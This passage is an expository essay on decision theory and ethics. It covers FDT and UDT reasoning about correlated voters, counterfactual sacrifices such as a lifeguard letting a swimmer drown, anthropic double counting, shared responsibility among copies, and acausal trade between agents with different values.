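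Roemer's rule looks more like a moral principle because the agent follows it at her own expense, whatever other people do. But its connection to Kant is loose. A Kantian optimizer seeks the highest payoff, and *Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* mentions that Roemer's idea could instead be read as a form of rule utilitarianism.

### "What if everyone did that?"

Utilitarians are *consequentialists*, who judge right and wrong by consequences alone. An *act* consequentialist considers the consequences of each act separately. *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides* (Greene and Levinstein, 2020) gives the example of Molly, who thinks that everyone will be better off if Stephen becomes president. She knows that her vote is very unlikely to matter, and getting to the polls is inconvenient. An act consequentialist may tell her to stay home. Many people would ask Molly what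 would happen if all of Stephen's supporters stayed home.

This question goes further than the requirement to judge similar cases alike. The philosopher R. M. Hare held that if an act is right for one person, it is right for anyone else in a relevantly similar position. An act consequentialist can agree and still tell each of Stephen's supporters that she may stay home. The objection is that Stephen will lose if they all follow this advice.

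A rule consequentialist tries to meet the objection by evaluating rules instead of acts. In Brad Hooker's version, an act is wrong if it is forbidden by the moral code that would do the most good if 90% of each new generation accepted it. He can't set the figure at 100%, because the best code for a world where everyone accepted it would have no rules for dealing with wrongdoers. Greene and Levinstein consider the 90% figure arbitrary, as do some rule consequentialists. They also think Hooker's theory answers the wrong question, because when Molly wonders what would happen if everyone stayed home, she isn't thinking about how to educate the next generation.

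Their alternative, *generalized act consequentialism*, uses FDT and keeps the act consequentialist's impartial account of what is good, so the utility in FDT's formula measures how good an outcome is for everyone. Molly considers what would happen if her algorithm returned "stay home" for everyone who reasons as she does, so she votes. She votes even if she is sure that the others will too. In that case, EDT would give her no reason to vote, since her vote would tell her nothing new about theirs.

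This theory and Hooker's can recommend the same act, but Hooker imagines 90% of people accepting a code whether or not anyone will accept it. Greene and Levinstein consider only the agents who are actually similar to the person choosing. For instance, Jimmy wonders whether to buy a can of cola from a company whose mine is making people ill. He shouldn't buy it if enough shoppers reason as he does to make a boycott work, but he may as well if hardly anyone reasons that way.

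The theory's verdicts then depend on who counts as similar. Greene and Levinstein leave this open and suggest that moral philosophers choose the standard of similarity that best fits their moral convictions. They see this flexibility as an advantage, but it resembles what they criticise in Hooker, who also adjusts his theory to get acceptable verdicts. An agent who uses FDT to make money can't widen the group of people whose choices depend on her function just because she wants more people to cooperate. If philosophers choose the group to fit their convictions, those convictions determine much of what the theory requires.

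The theory also needs moral input for its account of the good. Greene and Levinstein note that someone who only wants her own candidate to win can vote for the same reason as Molly without feeling morally obligated.

### A vote with 200 people who think alike

Suppose 1,000 people can vote for a measure, and it passes if at least 500 of them do. Each voter loses 1, and if the measure passes, all 1,000 gain 10. 800 of them decide independently, each with an even chance of voting. The other 200 share a decision procedure, so either they all vote or they all stay home.

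About 400 of the 800 independent people will vote, with a standard deviation of √(800 × ½ × ½), or roughly 14. If the 200 vote, the measure fails only if fewer than 300 independent people vote. If the 200 stay home, it passes only if at least 500 do. Both results are about seven standard deviations from the mean, so each has a probability of less than one in a trillion. The shared choice therefore almost always decides the outcome.

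A single vote decides the result only if exactly 499 other people vote. A member of the 200 who follows CDT treats the choices of the other 199 as fixed. Whether she expects them to vote or stay home, her chance of deciding the result is less than one in a trillion. Her vote is therefore worth less than ten trillionths to her if she is selfish, and less than a hundred-millionth if she values everyone's gains and costs equally. Voting costs 1, so she stays home in both cases.

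A member who follows FDT compares the two outputs of the shared procedure:

| | All 200 vote | All 200 stay home |
|---|---|---|
| **Measure passes** | almost certainly | almost never |
| **Payoff to each of the 200** | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0 |
| **Total payoff to all 1,000** | 10,000 − 200 − 400 = 9,400 | −400 |

A selfish member votes because 9 is better than 0, and an altruistic member votes because 9,400 is better than −400, where the 400 is the average cost to the independent voters. Someone watching them vote can't tell which of them cares about other people.

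Selfish and altruistic members act differently if the payoffs change. If the measure is worth only 0.5 to each person, selfish members stay home because voting would leave each of them 0.5 worse off. Altruistic members still vote, because the whole population gains 500 from the measure and loses only 200 from their voting.

Suppose the measure gives 10 to each of the 200 but takes 5 from each of the other 800, and assume the 800 still vote for it at even odds. Selfish members vote and gain 9 each. Altruistic members stay home, because their voting would change the total by 2,000 − 4,000 − 200 = −2,200. The selfish members are choosing for every instance of their procedure, and they use that power to take money from everyone else.

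Altruists can also have a good reason to vote even if they share a procedure with no one. If all 999 other people decided independently at even odds, a single vote would decide the result about 2.5% of the time. That vote would be worth about 0.25 to a selfish voter and about 250 to an altruist, so the altruist should vote even if she follows CDT. *Utilitarianism and Voting* makes a similar argument about real elections. In a competitive race, voting for the better candidate has roughly the same expected value as giving one person the benefit each person would get if that candidate won.

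The economist John Harsanyi used a harder example to defend rule utilitarianism. A measure passes only if all 1,000 voters turn out, and he argued that act utilitarians will stay home unless they are reasonably sure that everyone else will vote. Schwarz shows in *Consequentialism and voting* that they need far less confidence. If each vote reduces utility by 1 and passing the measure adds 2,000 in total, an act utilitarian should vote if she thinks there is at least a 1 in 2,000 chance that the other 999 will.

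A commenter replied that a group of act utilitarians could still get stuck. If nobody has voted in the past, each has good reason to expect that nobody will vote this time, and so to stay home. People who know they share a procedure don't have this problem, because they compare everyone voting with nobody voting. But they shouldn't always vote. Schwarz points out that someone may forget or be unable to come. If the chance that someone will be absent is more than one half, a group whose members always vote will waste more on average than it gains. FDT agents would include that risk in their calculation, whereas people who follow a simple rule to vote would not.

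Real voters are only partly alike. Yudkowsky suggests in *'Rationality' of voting in elections* that a larger group may share the decision to vote than the decision whom to vote for. This could remove the reason to vote, because if the same reasoning sends 100 supporters and 100 opponents of a measure to the polls, their votes cancel out and they would all do better to stay home.

### McAllister's deontologist

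The voting example treats the shared procedure as a means to an outcome. In a 2010 forum post, McAllister proposed instead thinking of a UDT agent as someone who cares only about acting rightly. He wanted to understand what she might be thinking when she hands over $100 in counterfactual mugging. Someone building an agent has a clear reason to make her pay, since the builder doesn't yet know how the coin will land, but it is harder to see why the agent herself would pay once she knows.

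McAllister described three ways to imagine her thoughts. She might regard all possible worlds as equally real and see herself as acting in all of them at once. She might believe that only one world is actual but still care about what happens in the others. McAllister preferred to imagine that she cares only about the actual world, and only about whether her act in it is right. An act is right, for her, if it scores highest on a fixed formula her builder gave her. The formula refers to other possible worlds, but she needn't believe in them or care about them, any more than someone who uses imaginary numbers has to believe they exist.

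McAllister called this agent "the ultimate deontologist". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, most deontologists hold that some choices are wrong however good their consequences. On McAllister's reading, the agent who pays doesn't feel cheated. She has lost $100, but she has done the right thing, which is all she wanted. To take something she really valued, a predictor would have to ask for utility instead of dollars, and would fail because whatever she did would turn out to be what she valued most.

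Commenters objected that any agent fits this description. Nesov remarked that for a program that adds one to a number, the right thing is to return the number plus one. Saying that an agent does what its algorithm counts as right therefore doesn't distinguish UDT from anything else. Another commenter said that how an agent chooses needn't match what makes it happy. An agent might always take the first option on a list and still be delighted when this happens to win it a million dollars.

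The commenter also objected that a UDT agent's formula may have nothing to do with rights, virtues or moral laws, and thought it would be better to say that all deontologists are updateless than that all updateless agents are deontologists. McAllister replied that he found an agent with strange principles easier to understand than one who cares as much about merely possible worlds as about the actual one.

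He also changed the post's title from "UDT agents are deontologists" to "UDT agents as deontologists", to make clear that he was offering a way to picture such agents, not a claim about what they are. He said that this picture doesn't help explain UDT as a decision theory. After criticism from Nesov, he added that it applies only when the agent's utility function has the standard form, a sum over worlds of each world's probability times the utility of what happens there.

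That calculation shows where UDT stops resembling deontology. If the prize for being someone who pays were $50 instead of $10,000, paying $100 would lose $25 on average, and a UDT agent would refuse. What she considers right depends on the payoffs. She ignores the consequences in her own world only because she has already weighed the consequences across all the possible worlds.

The same point applies to a standard case in moral philosophy, in which a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy one and using his organs. Suppose that she follows UDT and wants as many people as possible to live. If patients can predict what surgeons like her would do, a policy of killing would drive healthy people away from hospitals and more people would die, so her best policy is never to kill a patient. But if nobody could ever predict or discover what she did, her best policy would be to kill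 the healthy patient. A deontologist who thinks that killing the innocent is forbidden would refuse in both situations.

### A moral principle as the shared core

Nesov has suggested another way morality might enter. He describes an updateless agent as letting a different, more ignorant agent decide, and then doing what that agent says. She chooses whom to follow in advance, based on what sort of agent the other is, without looking at the policy it will recommend. Many versions of her in different possible worlds can follow the same agent, which gives their actions a common source. Nesov adds that they could follow a moral principle in this way, as long as it takes the form of an agent that can make decisions.

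People would then adopt their shared logical core, whereas the twins have theirs without choosing it. Suppose the 200 voters don't naturally think alike, but each decides to follow the principle "vote whenever the good our votes would do outweighs the trouble of casting them". Each can work out what the principle requires without talking to the others, and the result determines all 200 votes.

If each voter decided on the day whether following the principle suited her, the voters would not all reach the same answer and the measure might fail. So people who follow such a principle have reason to obey it without reconsidering each time, which is part of what we mean by saying that it has authority over them.

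This doesn't explain why anyone should follow the principle. Suppose one of the 800 independent people considers joining the 200. Her vote would almost never matter, so if her decision to join doesn't depend on the same function as theirs, she has nothing to gain by joining. If it does, she may have a reason to join, but that reason comes from her own goals and from a dependence that existed before she adopted the principle. She might instead join because she believes the principle is right, but then she already accepts its authority, which doesn't come from the number of people who follow it.

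The 200 could also have adopted the principle "vote for whatever benefits the 200 of us". It would coordinate them just as well, and they would use it to pass the measure that takes 5 from everyone else. Since the 200 could share either principle, being shared can't be what makes one moral and the other not.

Most people also think that a moral principle applies to those who reject it. Someone who breaks a promise has done wrong even if she never cared about promises, whereas a shared computation determines only the acts of those who run it.

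## What does an agent owe to people in other possible worlds?

The output of a shared procedure also affects people who don't run it. An agent who follows UDT weighs what happens to them even in worlds that her evidence has ruled out. In the original counterfactual mugging this costs her only $100. If she cares about other people, the same reasoning can lead her to let someone die for the sake of people who never existed.

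### Three kinds of other world

Some other worlds may exist beyond our reach. The universe may extend too far for any signal to cross it, and on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics it keeps splitting into branches that lose contact with each other. Anyone who lives in such a place is as real as we are. Suppose an agent has an exact double in a distant galaxy, and each of them sees a child fall into a pond. According to FDT, a single output of their shared decision procedure saves both children, whereas a follower of CDT thinks she can help only the child in front of her. If distance makes no difference to what we owe a stranger, an agent who follows FDT should count the distant child as well as the near one.

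David Lewis believed that every possible world exists. Critics objected that, if so, whatever a person does, some counterpart of hers does the opposite, so she can't change the total amount of good and bad. A one-boxer can reply that many of her counterparts reason as she does, so their choices aren't independent of hers. This helps only if her choice makes a difference to how many of them act well, or to how much their worlds count. If every combination of choices occurs anyway, the total stays the same.

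Other worlds are possibilities that evidence has ruled out. A coin that landed tails could have landed heads, but on the ordinary view nobody lives in the heads world. The forum essay *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* says that such a world "simply doesn't exist", and gives this as a reason to stop deciding as if the coin had not yet landed.

Such a world can still matter morally. *Modal Ethics* (2018) takes it as settled that merely possible people have moral significance, and asks how far the same is true of merely possible worlds. These worlds matter in an everyday sense when we judge someone's action by comparing this world with another she could have brought about. A surgeon who saves one of your legs has done well if you would otherwise have lost both, and badly if she could easily have saved both. But her duty is to you, the patient in this world. In counterfactual mugging,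 the agent makes a sacrifice in this world for the sake of the other one, and justifying that requires a further argument.

Finally, some worlds turn out to be logically impossible, such as one where an even digit of pi is odd. Once a UDT agent has calculated the digit, there is no possible person she could help by paying. But Dai added, in a comment under the post *Torture vs dust vs the presumptuous philosopher*, that she still treats both results as possible if the predictor merely tells her the digit. If 100 people will be in danger if the digit is odd, then until she calculates it herself, she has the same reason to protect them as she would if the danger depended on a coin that hadn't landed.

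### A lifeguard's choice

A lifeguard sees a swimmer in trouble and can easily save him. An honest predictor, who never errs, tells her that it tossed a fair coin earlier and the coin landed tails. It asks her to let the swimmer drown. If the coin had landed heads, he would have been safe, but 100 other people would have been on a sinking ferry. The predictor would have saved them if and only if the lifeguard would let the swimmer drown on tails. She has never heard of this arrangement before. The two policies save these numbers of people:

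| | Tails | Heads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Let the swimmer drown on tails** | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| **Save the swimmer on tails** | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

A UDT agent who values all lives equally lets him drown, because doing so saves 49.5 more people on average. As in the version with money, the predictor only needs to be more than 50.5% accurate.

The swimmer has a strong complaint. He is about to die, the lifeguard could save him, and nobody benefits from his death. The people who would have been on the ferry are safe at home. We can even suppose that the predictor tossed the coin a century ago and that the ferry passengers would have been born only if it had landed heads. The swimmer then dies for people who never exist and whom his rescue can't harm.

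Another lifeguard might care just as much about strangers, update on the coin landing tails, and save him. The two women agree about the value of a life but disagree about whether to count the deaths that would have happened if the coin had landed heads, so he isn't accusing the first lifeguard of selfishness.

The forum post *SUDT*, which sets out a "simple updateless decision theory", describes a case in which humanity's survival is at stake. A predictor tosses a coin that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads, and it lands heads. The agent must then choose between giving humanity a wonderful future and wiping it out. If the coin had landed tails, the predictor would have saved humanity if it expected her to choose destruction on heads, and wiped humanity out otherwise. Before the toss, a policy of choosing destruction on heads therefore gives humanity a 99.9% chance of survival, compared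 with 0.1% for the kinder policy. So the post recommends that she choose destruction, although she knows that this will kill everyone.

### What everyone would have accepted

The lifeguard can tell the swimmer that he would have wanted her to have this policy if she had asked him beforehand. This resembles a well-known way of testing moral principles. Harsanyi asked what someone would choose if she had an equal chance of being anyone affected. The philosopher John Rawls asked what people would agree to behind a "veil of ignorance", where they don't know who they are and can't assign probabilities to the positions they might hold.

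Harsanyi's test supports the lifeguard if all 101 people already exist when the predictor tosses the coin. Someone who might equally well be any of them has these chances of dying:

- If the lifeguard would let the swimmer drown: 1/101 × ½, or about 0.5%
- If she would save him: 100/101 × ½, or about 49.5%

Rawls's test is less clear. On a common reading, people behind his veil choose the arrangement whose worst position is least bad. Drowning is the worst position under either policy, so the policies tie. People behind the veil could then prefer the policy under which fewer people might drown, which again favours the lifeguard. But Rawls designed his test for the basic institutions of a society and may not have wanted to apply it to a single rescue.

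In the case from *SUDT*, before the toss, each person alive faces a 99.9% chance of death under one policy and a 0.1% chance under the other. They could all accept the second policy out of self-interest, even knowing exactly who they are. The lifeguard can't justify her policy to the swimmer this way. If he had known that he would be the one in danger on tails, he would have rejected it, because it gives him a 50% chance of drowning and the alternative gives him none.

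So her reply requires ignorance both of how the coin landed and of who one is. UDT supplies only the first. The second comes from the moral idea that everyone's interests count equally, which someone could reject while remaining updateless. For example, a UDT agent who cared only about the swimmer would save him.

Not everyone accepts that a person must bear a loss because he would have agreed to the risk without knowing who he was. In the dissertation *One by one*, Steuwer argues that people lead separate lives and matter individually, and that this limits how we may justify moral principles. Someone who takes this view may compare the swimmer's claim with each ferry passenger's claim separately. Once the coin has landed tails, no passenger has a competing claim.

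The veil also works poorly for people who never exist. If 100 people would have been born only if the coin had landed heads, those behind the veil would have to be ignorant of whether they exist. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, doubts whether the veil can extend that far. To calculate what a person behind it would choose, we would first have to decide how bad it is never to be born and how likely she was to exist.

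Mogensen (2025) changes the veil to deal with justice between generations, which brings it closer to UDT. If the people behind the veil all belong to one generation, nothing they decide can cause earlier generations to have saved for them, so they seem to have little reason to choose a principle that requires saving. Mogensen proposes that they choose by the news value of their decision, as followers of EDT do. Deciding to save is then good news, because it is evidence that earlier generations saved too. Like the lifeguard, they choose partly because of people their choice doesn't causally affect. But those earlier generations actually lived, so the proposal doesn't show that anyone has duties to people who never exist.

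The lifeguard's policy is easier to defend if the arrangement is common. Suppose 1,000 beaches each have a lifeguard, a predictor and a separate coin. About 500 coins land tails, so about 500 swimmers drown, while the predictors save about 50,000 people on the other beaches. A swimmer who drowns still loses everything, but his lifeguard can point to real people who are alive because lifeguards like her have this policy, which she couldn't do if there were only one coin and it landed tails.

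If the heads branch exists, as it would after a quantum coin toss on the many-worlds interpretation, even one toss is like the thousand beaches. Let m be the lifeguard's probability that there is a heads branch that counts as much as her own. If she lets the swimmer drown, one person dies here and an average of 100 × m people are saved there, so an altruist should let the swimmer drown if m is above 1%. She can reason this way without being updateless, and be certain that the coin landed tails here, as long as she accepts that her choice determines the predictor's forecast in the other branch.

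These cases give the lifeguard a good reason to commit in advance, while the ferry passengers might still be the ones who need help. They give her less reason to let the swimmer drown if she made no commitment and there is no other branch. Her only justification would then be an agreement that nobody made and that the swimmer would have joined only without knowing who he was.

### Caring less about worlds one isn't in

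A person might accept UDT's way of calculating but care only about what happens in her own world. One commenter on *SUDT* described an agent who assigns the same value to every outcome in worlds she doesn't inhabit, however good or bad that outcome is for other people. In the case where humanity's survival is at stake, she chooses the wonderful future. She doesn't need to update to do so, because by her standards none of her choices can make the other world better or worse. The commenter concluded that the theory needs a further rule about which values an agent may have, such as a veil of ignorance that excludes selfish ones.

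The post's author replied that an agent's values are part of the decision problem, and that a decision theory shouldn't restrict them. If someone doesn't care about worlds without her, then under the theory, she should act accordingly. UDT therefore can't show that we owe anything to people in other worlds, only what to do if we already care about them.

The author also doubted that many people have such values. He imagined being only a possible person whose choices somehow affected the real world, and found that he would care what happened there. He also pointed out that ignoring worlds without oneself isn't always equivalent to updating on one's existence. Suppose a predictor creates an agent only if it expects her to press a button. To decide whether to press it, she has to compare a world where she exists with the fixed value she has given to worlds where she doesn't. She presses the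 button only if that value is low enough. Someone who updates on the fact that she exists doesn't need to assign a value to worlds without her.

Dai has suggested a compromise in which an agent's concern for other people is updateless, but her concern for herself changes as she makes observations. A lifeguard who follows it still lets the swimmer drown, since he and the ferry passengers are all other people to her. The compromise makes a difference if the predictor asks for *her* life instead. Suppose she values her own life as much as the lives of w strangers. If she is entirely updateless, she compares ½ × 100 with ½ × w, and gives up her life if w is below 100. Under one natural version of the compromise, she gives her own life its full weight because she knows that the coin landed tails, so she compares 50 with w and refuses if w is above 50.

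Dai also considered an agent that cares less about other worlds. If the predictor asks for $100 in this world and offers $101 in the other, an updateless agent pays, but an agent that gives the other world even slightly less weight may refuse.

An agent whose self-concern changes in this way may not want to keep it. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai imagines someone who is about to be copied. One copy will choose between one unit of pleasure for herself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, the person would like that copy to choose the two units, since she might become either copy. But a selfish copy would take the one unit for herself, so the person has a reason to make herself less selfish before she is copied.

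Dai describes one way selfishness might develop. An agent begins by caring about everyone, and each time she observes something, she stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation. If humans are like this, they could freeze their present values, or decide that the narrowing was a mistake and undo it. Someone who rewound her values to before her first observation would no longer be selfish. She would be behind something like Harsanyi's veil, because nothing would identify any one person in the world as her. Dai didn't know whether people ought to rewind their values, and thought they might reasonably keep a decision theory that was less alien to them.

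### How selfish and altruistic copies choose

For agents with copies, even the line between oneself and others is unclear. Armstrong examines this with the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which Beauty wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Each time she wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Philosophers disagree about whether she should consider tails more likely than heads when she wakes. Armstrong avoids this question by asking only what she should pay for the coupon.

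Armstrong also discusses a version where researchers create one woman on heads and two identical women on tails. They all reason alike, so on tails either both buy the coupon or neither does. If x is the price in pounds, the most that each should pay depends on what she cares about:

| What she cares about | Expected gain | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| **Total gain of all the copies** | ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 1.5x | about 67p |
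| **Average gain per copy** | ½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x = 0.5 − x | 50p |
| **Her own gain, where "she" is whoever wakes on heads** | ½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x = 0.5 − x | 50p |
| **Her own gain, where "she" is one particular body** | ½ × (1 − x) − ¼ × x = 0.5 − 0.75x | about 67p |

If the coupon costs 60p, an altruist who adds up everyone's gains buys it, but one who averages them doesn't. The first altruist will pay more because on tails the same choice also benefits another copy, even if she doesn't think tails is more likely.

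Selfish copies disagree for a different reason. Some care about whichever woman exists if the coin lands heads, since she would have exactly their thoughts. Others identify with a particular body, which has only an even chance of existing in that case. If the other body wakes instead, they lose nothing by their own standards, so they are willing to pay more. The average-gain altruist's highest price also depends on whom she includes in the average, and it rises to just below 67p if she adds a large outside population.

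Armstrong extends these results to agents who aren't identical. In his *anthropic decision theory*, an agent looks for a "self-confirming linking", a belief about how two agents' choices are related that comes true if both hold it. In a prisoner's dilemma, "we will choose alike" qualifies because two players who believe it will both cooperate. If they instead believe "we will choose differently", both will defect, making the belief false. Armstrong regards his theory as UDT and FDT applied to problems about which observer an agent is.

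In one of these problems, the universe contains either one philosopher of a certain kind or a trillion trillion of them, and the physical evidence favours neither. A selfish philosopher should bet on the larger universe only at even odds or better, since he will collect at most one prize. One who values everyone's gains equally should accept odds of up to a trillion trillion to one, because if he is right, all the others win their bets too. But he can't count the winnings of selfish philosophers, because their choices aren't linked to his.

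Dai described an uncomfortable consequence for altruists in *Torture vs dust vs the presumptuous philosopher*. In the thought experiment, two physical theories are equally likely, and one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A $1 experiment would show which is true. If people skip it and assume they live in the larger universe, but they actually live in the smaller one, a power plant explodes and kills someone. A UDT agent's procedure runs about a trillion times as often in the larger universe, so skipping the experiment saves a trillion people a dollar each for every person it kills. Whether the agent should skip it depends on whether many tiny benefits can outweigh a death. Dai concluded that UDT turns puzzles about what to infer from one's own existence into ethical problems. A commenter who cared only about whichever universe was real thought the agent should pay the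 $1.

### Counting the same good twice

An agent who adds up the benefits of a shared choice can easily overstate them. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, suppose she can win $1 at each waking if the coin landed tails, but loses some larger sum if it landed heads. There are two reasonable ways to calculate how much she should risk:

- She keeps the original probability of one half for tails, and credits her choice with the winnings from both wakings. She then expects ½ × $2 from tails, so she risks up to $2.
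- She raises the probability of tails to two thirds, because tails produces twice as many wakings, and counts only the $1 she wins at this waking. She then expects ⅔ × $1 from tails against a ⅓ chance of losing, so again she risks up to $2.

If she raises the probability and also counts both wakings, she expects ⅔ × $2 from tails and has a ⅓ chance of losing, so she will risk up to $4. Hebbar traced these four-to-one odds to double counting. Armstrong notes that followers of CDT and EDT generally make the same choices if only one of them favours worlds with more observers, because the CDT agent counts the extra waking in her probabilities and the EDT agent counts it in her winnings.

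This mistake could lead Sleeping Beauty to kill more people than she saves. Suppose that each time she wakes, she can press a button that saves one stranger if the coin landed tails and kills three if it landed heads. If she counts the tails awakenings twice, she expects to save ⅔ × 2 − ⅓ × 3 = ⅓ of a life, so she presses. If researchers repeat the experiment 1,000 times, about 500 coins land tails and she saves about 1,000 people, but the other 500 land heads and she kills about 1,500.

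*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that it can nevertheless be rational to use both the higher probability and the fact that one's choice settles several acts. It discusses an example by the philosopher Rachael Briggs in which an agent who does this loses money however the coin lands. With round numbers, Sleeping Beauty accepts a bet on Sunday that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails. Each time she wakes, which is once on heads and twice on tails, she accepts another bet that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. She ends up $2 poorer either way. According to the essay, she would commit on Sunday to refusing the later bets if she could. If she can't, the essay holds that she should decide by what she believes when she wakes, and that it is irrelevant that someone choosing on Sunday would have rejected the combination of bets.

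The essay adds that double counting arises only if Beauty cares about her other wakings. If she is selfish, she counts only the money she wins today. It would be strange if her beliefs about the coin had to depend on how generous she was. This is a fair point about belief, but she would still misjudge how much good she does. In the case with the button, she would report an expected benefit every time she woke, while the number of deaths kept growing.

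To measure how much good a shared choice does, we should count the combined effects of all its instances once in each world, and weight the worlds by probabilities that don't give extra weight to worlds with more instances. Using probabilities that do give those worlds extra weight is equally accurate if we credit each instance with only its own share of the effects.

*SUDT* includes a case where the difference decides whether humanity survives. The same biased coin has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. On heads, a predictor puts a million copies of the agent in green rooms. On tails, it puts one copy in a green room and the rest in red ones. Those in green rooms must name a side of the coin, and humanity survives only if they name the right one. Judging by the prior, they should say "tails", which is right 99.9% of the time. But a copy who updates on seeing that her room is green thinks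 heads is about 1,000 times as likely as tails. If she also takes full credit for the result in each world, she says "heads".

A commenter objected that she is only partly responsible for what the copies decide if the coin lands heads. The commenter put her share at one thousandth, but an equal share among a million copies is one millionth. If she multiplies her odds of 1,000 to 1 by one millionth, they become 1 to 1,000, and she says "tails".

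### Responsibility for the other instances

When people share the credit for an outcome, their shares add up to the good they did together. In the earlier example, 200 voters who think alike made the whole population better off by a total of 9,800 units. If each voter claimed to have done that much good, their claims would add up to 1,960,000 units. If they share the credit equally, each has done 49 units of good.

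But equal shares are a poor guide to blame. Suppose that a million copies of an agent can together prevent one death without giving anything up, and they all refuse. Each one's share is a millionth of a death. Yet if FDT is right, each knew that the person would live if her decision function returned a different output. Having partners doesn't make an act less wicked. When two people push a boulder onto a third, we don't usually think each is guilty of only half a murder, even though only one person dies.

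None of the copies can excuse herself by saying that the others would have let the person die anyway, because a different output from their shared decision procedure would have changed what all of them did. An ordinary member of a crowd can sometimes truthfully give this excuse, because the others would have acted the same way whatever she decided.

It doesn't follow that each instance is to blame for everything the others do. Suppose that 100 copies in different cities each find a wallet and keep it. When one of them is deciding, she should count all 100 losses, because they all depend on the same output. Afterwards, each copy has one wallet to return to one owner. If we blamed every copy for all 100 thefts, we would assign blame for 10,000 thefts when only 100 took place. An agent can therefore have to consider more before she acts than she has to answer for afterwards. Her knowledge matters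 too. A copy who doesn't know that the others exist may be at fault for keeping the wallet she found, but she has not ignored the other 99 losses.

Some instances never act. In the lifeguard's case, the predictor's model outputs "let him drown" without hurting anyone. If the coin lands heads, the lifeguard herself does nothing wrong that day, though she would have let a man die if it had landed tails. The philosopher Kelly Sorensen holds that what people would have done affects how much praise or blame they deserve, but matters less than what they actually do. On this view, Oskar Schindler, who saved many Jewish workers from the Nazis, deserves more praise than someone who would have done the same but was born in another era and never had the opportunity.

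The lifeguard's responsibility likewise depends partly on how the coin landed. If it landed heads, the ferry passengers may have reason to be glad she is that kind of person, and the swimmer, who was never in danger, has at most a reason to think less of her. If it landed tails, she has let the swimmer drown, and his family can demand an explanation from her that they could not demand from any other instance of her decision procedure.

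## Do agents with different values owe each other anything because they reason alike?

The lifeguard already cared about strangers and had to decide which of them to count. Suppose instead that two agents care about entirely different things. They have no agreement and will never meet, but they make decisions in the same way. This similarity may give each a reason to further the other's goals, even if neither cares about those goals for their own sake.

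### The same method, different goals

A decision procedure takes an agent's goals as one of its inputs, so people can share a procedure and want different things. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld 2017) adapts a game of Hofstadter's for 20 people who reason alike and can't communicate. Each player can add $2 to the winnings of each of the other 19, or add $5 to her own. Each gets $38 if they all give, but only $5 if they all choose the $5. In one version the players are sadists, and the prizes are hours in which they may torture someone. They also do best if they all give, so their good reasoning leads to more torture.

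Some philosophers think that all rational agents would eventually discover the same moral truths and come to want the same things, which would leave them little to trade. Oesterheld replies that decision theory is about how to achieve goals and doesn't require anyone to change them. He also points out that Yudkowsky and the writer Brian Tomasik both think a choice can matter for more than its causal effects, but have very different values.

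### A trade between two galaxies

Anna wants only to reduce suffering, and Beth wants only for there to be more great art. They live in galaxies so far apart that no signal can pass between them, but each cares about what happens in both. Anna's galaxy has so little suffering left that reducing it further takes a lot of work, and hardly anyone there has tried to make art. Beth's galaxy is full of art, and much of the suffering in it would be easy to relieve. Each can therefore produce either 10 units of what she values, or 8 units of that and 6 of what the other values. The totals are:

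| | Beth keeps | Beth gives |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna keeps** | 10 each | Anna 16, Beth 8 |
| **Anna gives** | Anna 8, Beth 16 | 14 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever Beth does, Anna gets 2 more units by keeping, so a follower of CDT keeps.

As in the twin prisoner's dilemma, let r be the probability that Beth's choice comes from the same procedure as Anna's, and p the probability that Beth gives if it doesn't. Anna's expected totals are:

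- Give: r × 14 + (1 − r) × (8 + 6p)
- Keep: r × 10 + (1 − r) × (10 + 6p)

The difference is 6r − 2, so giving is better if r is above one third. If r is 0.5, Anna gains 1 unit on average by giving, and if r is 0.2, she loses 0.8. Oesterheld derives the general rule, which is to give when the benefit to the other agent is greater than the cost divided by r. He defines r as the difference that one's own giving makes to the probability that the other gives. (For a follower of FDT, only dependence on her own function counts.)

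Anna's and Beth's choices are linked only if both answer the same general question, one that leaves out their particular goals, such as whether to give up 2 so that the other gains 6. They can then choose a policy that applies to both of them. If Anna instead chooses only for the input "I want less suffering" and Beth only for "I want more art", both will keep, just as the guard and the inmate both defected.

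The trade must also leave both better off. If each lost 7 units by giving instead of 2, each would end up with 3 + 6 = 9 when both gave, less than the 10 they get by keeping. Anna must also be able to find out what Beth values, and Beth must care about what happens in Anna's galaxy. If Beth only wanted to look at beautiful paintings herself, Anna could do nothing for her.

### Trading without contact

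In ordinary trade, people can watch each other and stop dealing with anyone who cheats, so looking cooperative may be enough. Anna gains nothing by pretending, because Beth will never see what she does. Oesterheld points out that if Anna looks for ways to seem generous without giving anything up, she has reason to think that people who reason as she does are doing the same.

Contact could even end the cooperation. In one of Oesterheld's examples, a player in Hofstadter's game is about to post her answer when a postal worker, who predicts these games almost perfectly, tells her that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. Her choice is now almost no evidence about theirs, so she defects too. Then she realises that the postal worker told everyone something similar, which is why they all defected. An updateless agent avoids this because, before she hears the prediction, she settles on a policy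 of cooperating.

People show a similar pattern. Oesterheld cites an experiment in which 97% of players defected in a prisoner's dilemma when they knew the other player had defected, and 84% when they knew the other had cooperated. When they didn't know, only 63% defected. One would expect this if people treat their own choice as evidence of the other player's. But psychologists usually explain it as a mistake, and Oesterheld doubts that people often reason this way in daily life.

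In another kind of trade without contact, called *acausal trade*, the agents don't have to reason alike. Each has a detailed model of the other, such as a copy of her program, and gives only if the model indicates that the other would give in return. This threatens to go on forever, with Anna simulating Beth, who is simulating Anna, who is simulating Beth. Critch (2023), in *Acausal normalcy*, recommends using proofs instead of simulations, and cites a short result called Payor's lemma. Suppose Anna and Beth know that they both follow this rule: "Give if I can prove that, if it is provable that we will both give, then we will both give." They can reason as follows:

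1. Suppose it is provable that both will give. Then it is also provable that "if it is provable that we will both give, we will both give", since this follows from its second half.
2. That is the proof their rule asks for, so both give.
3. Steps 1 and 2 show that if it is provable that both will give, then both will give. Anna and Beth have now proved the statement in their rule without assuming anything.
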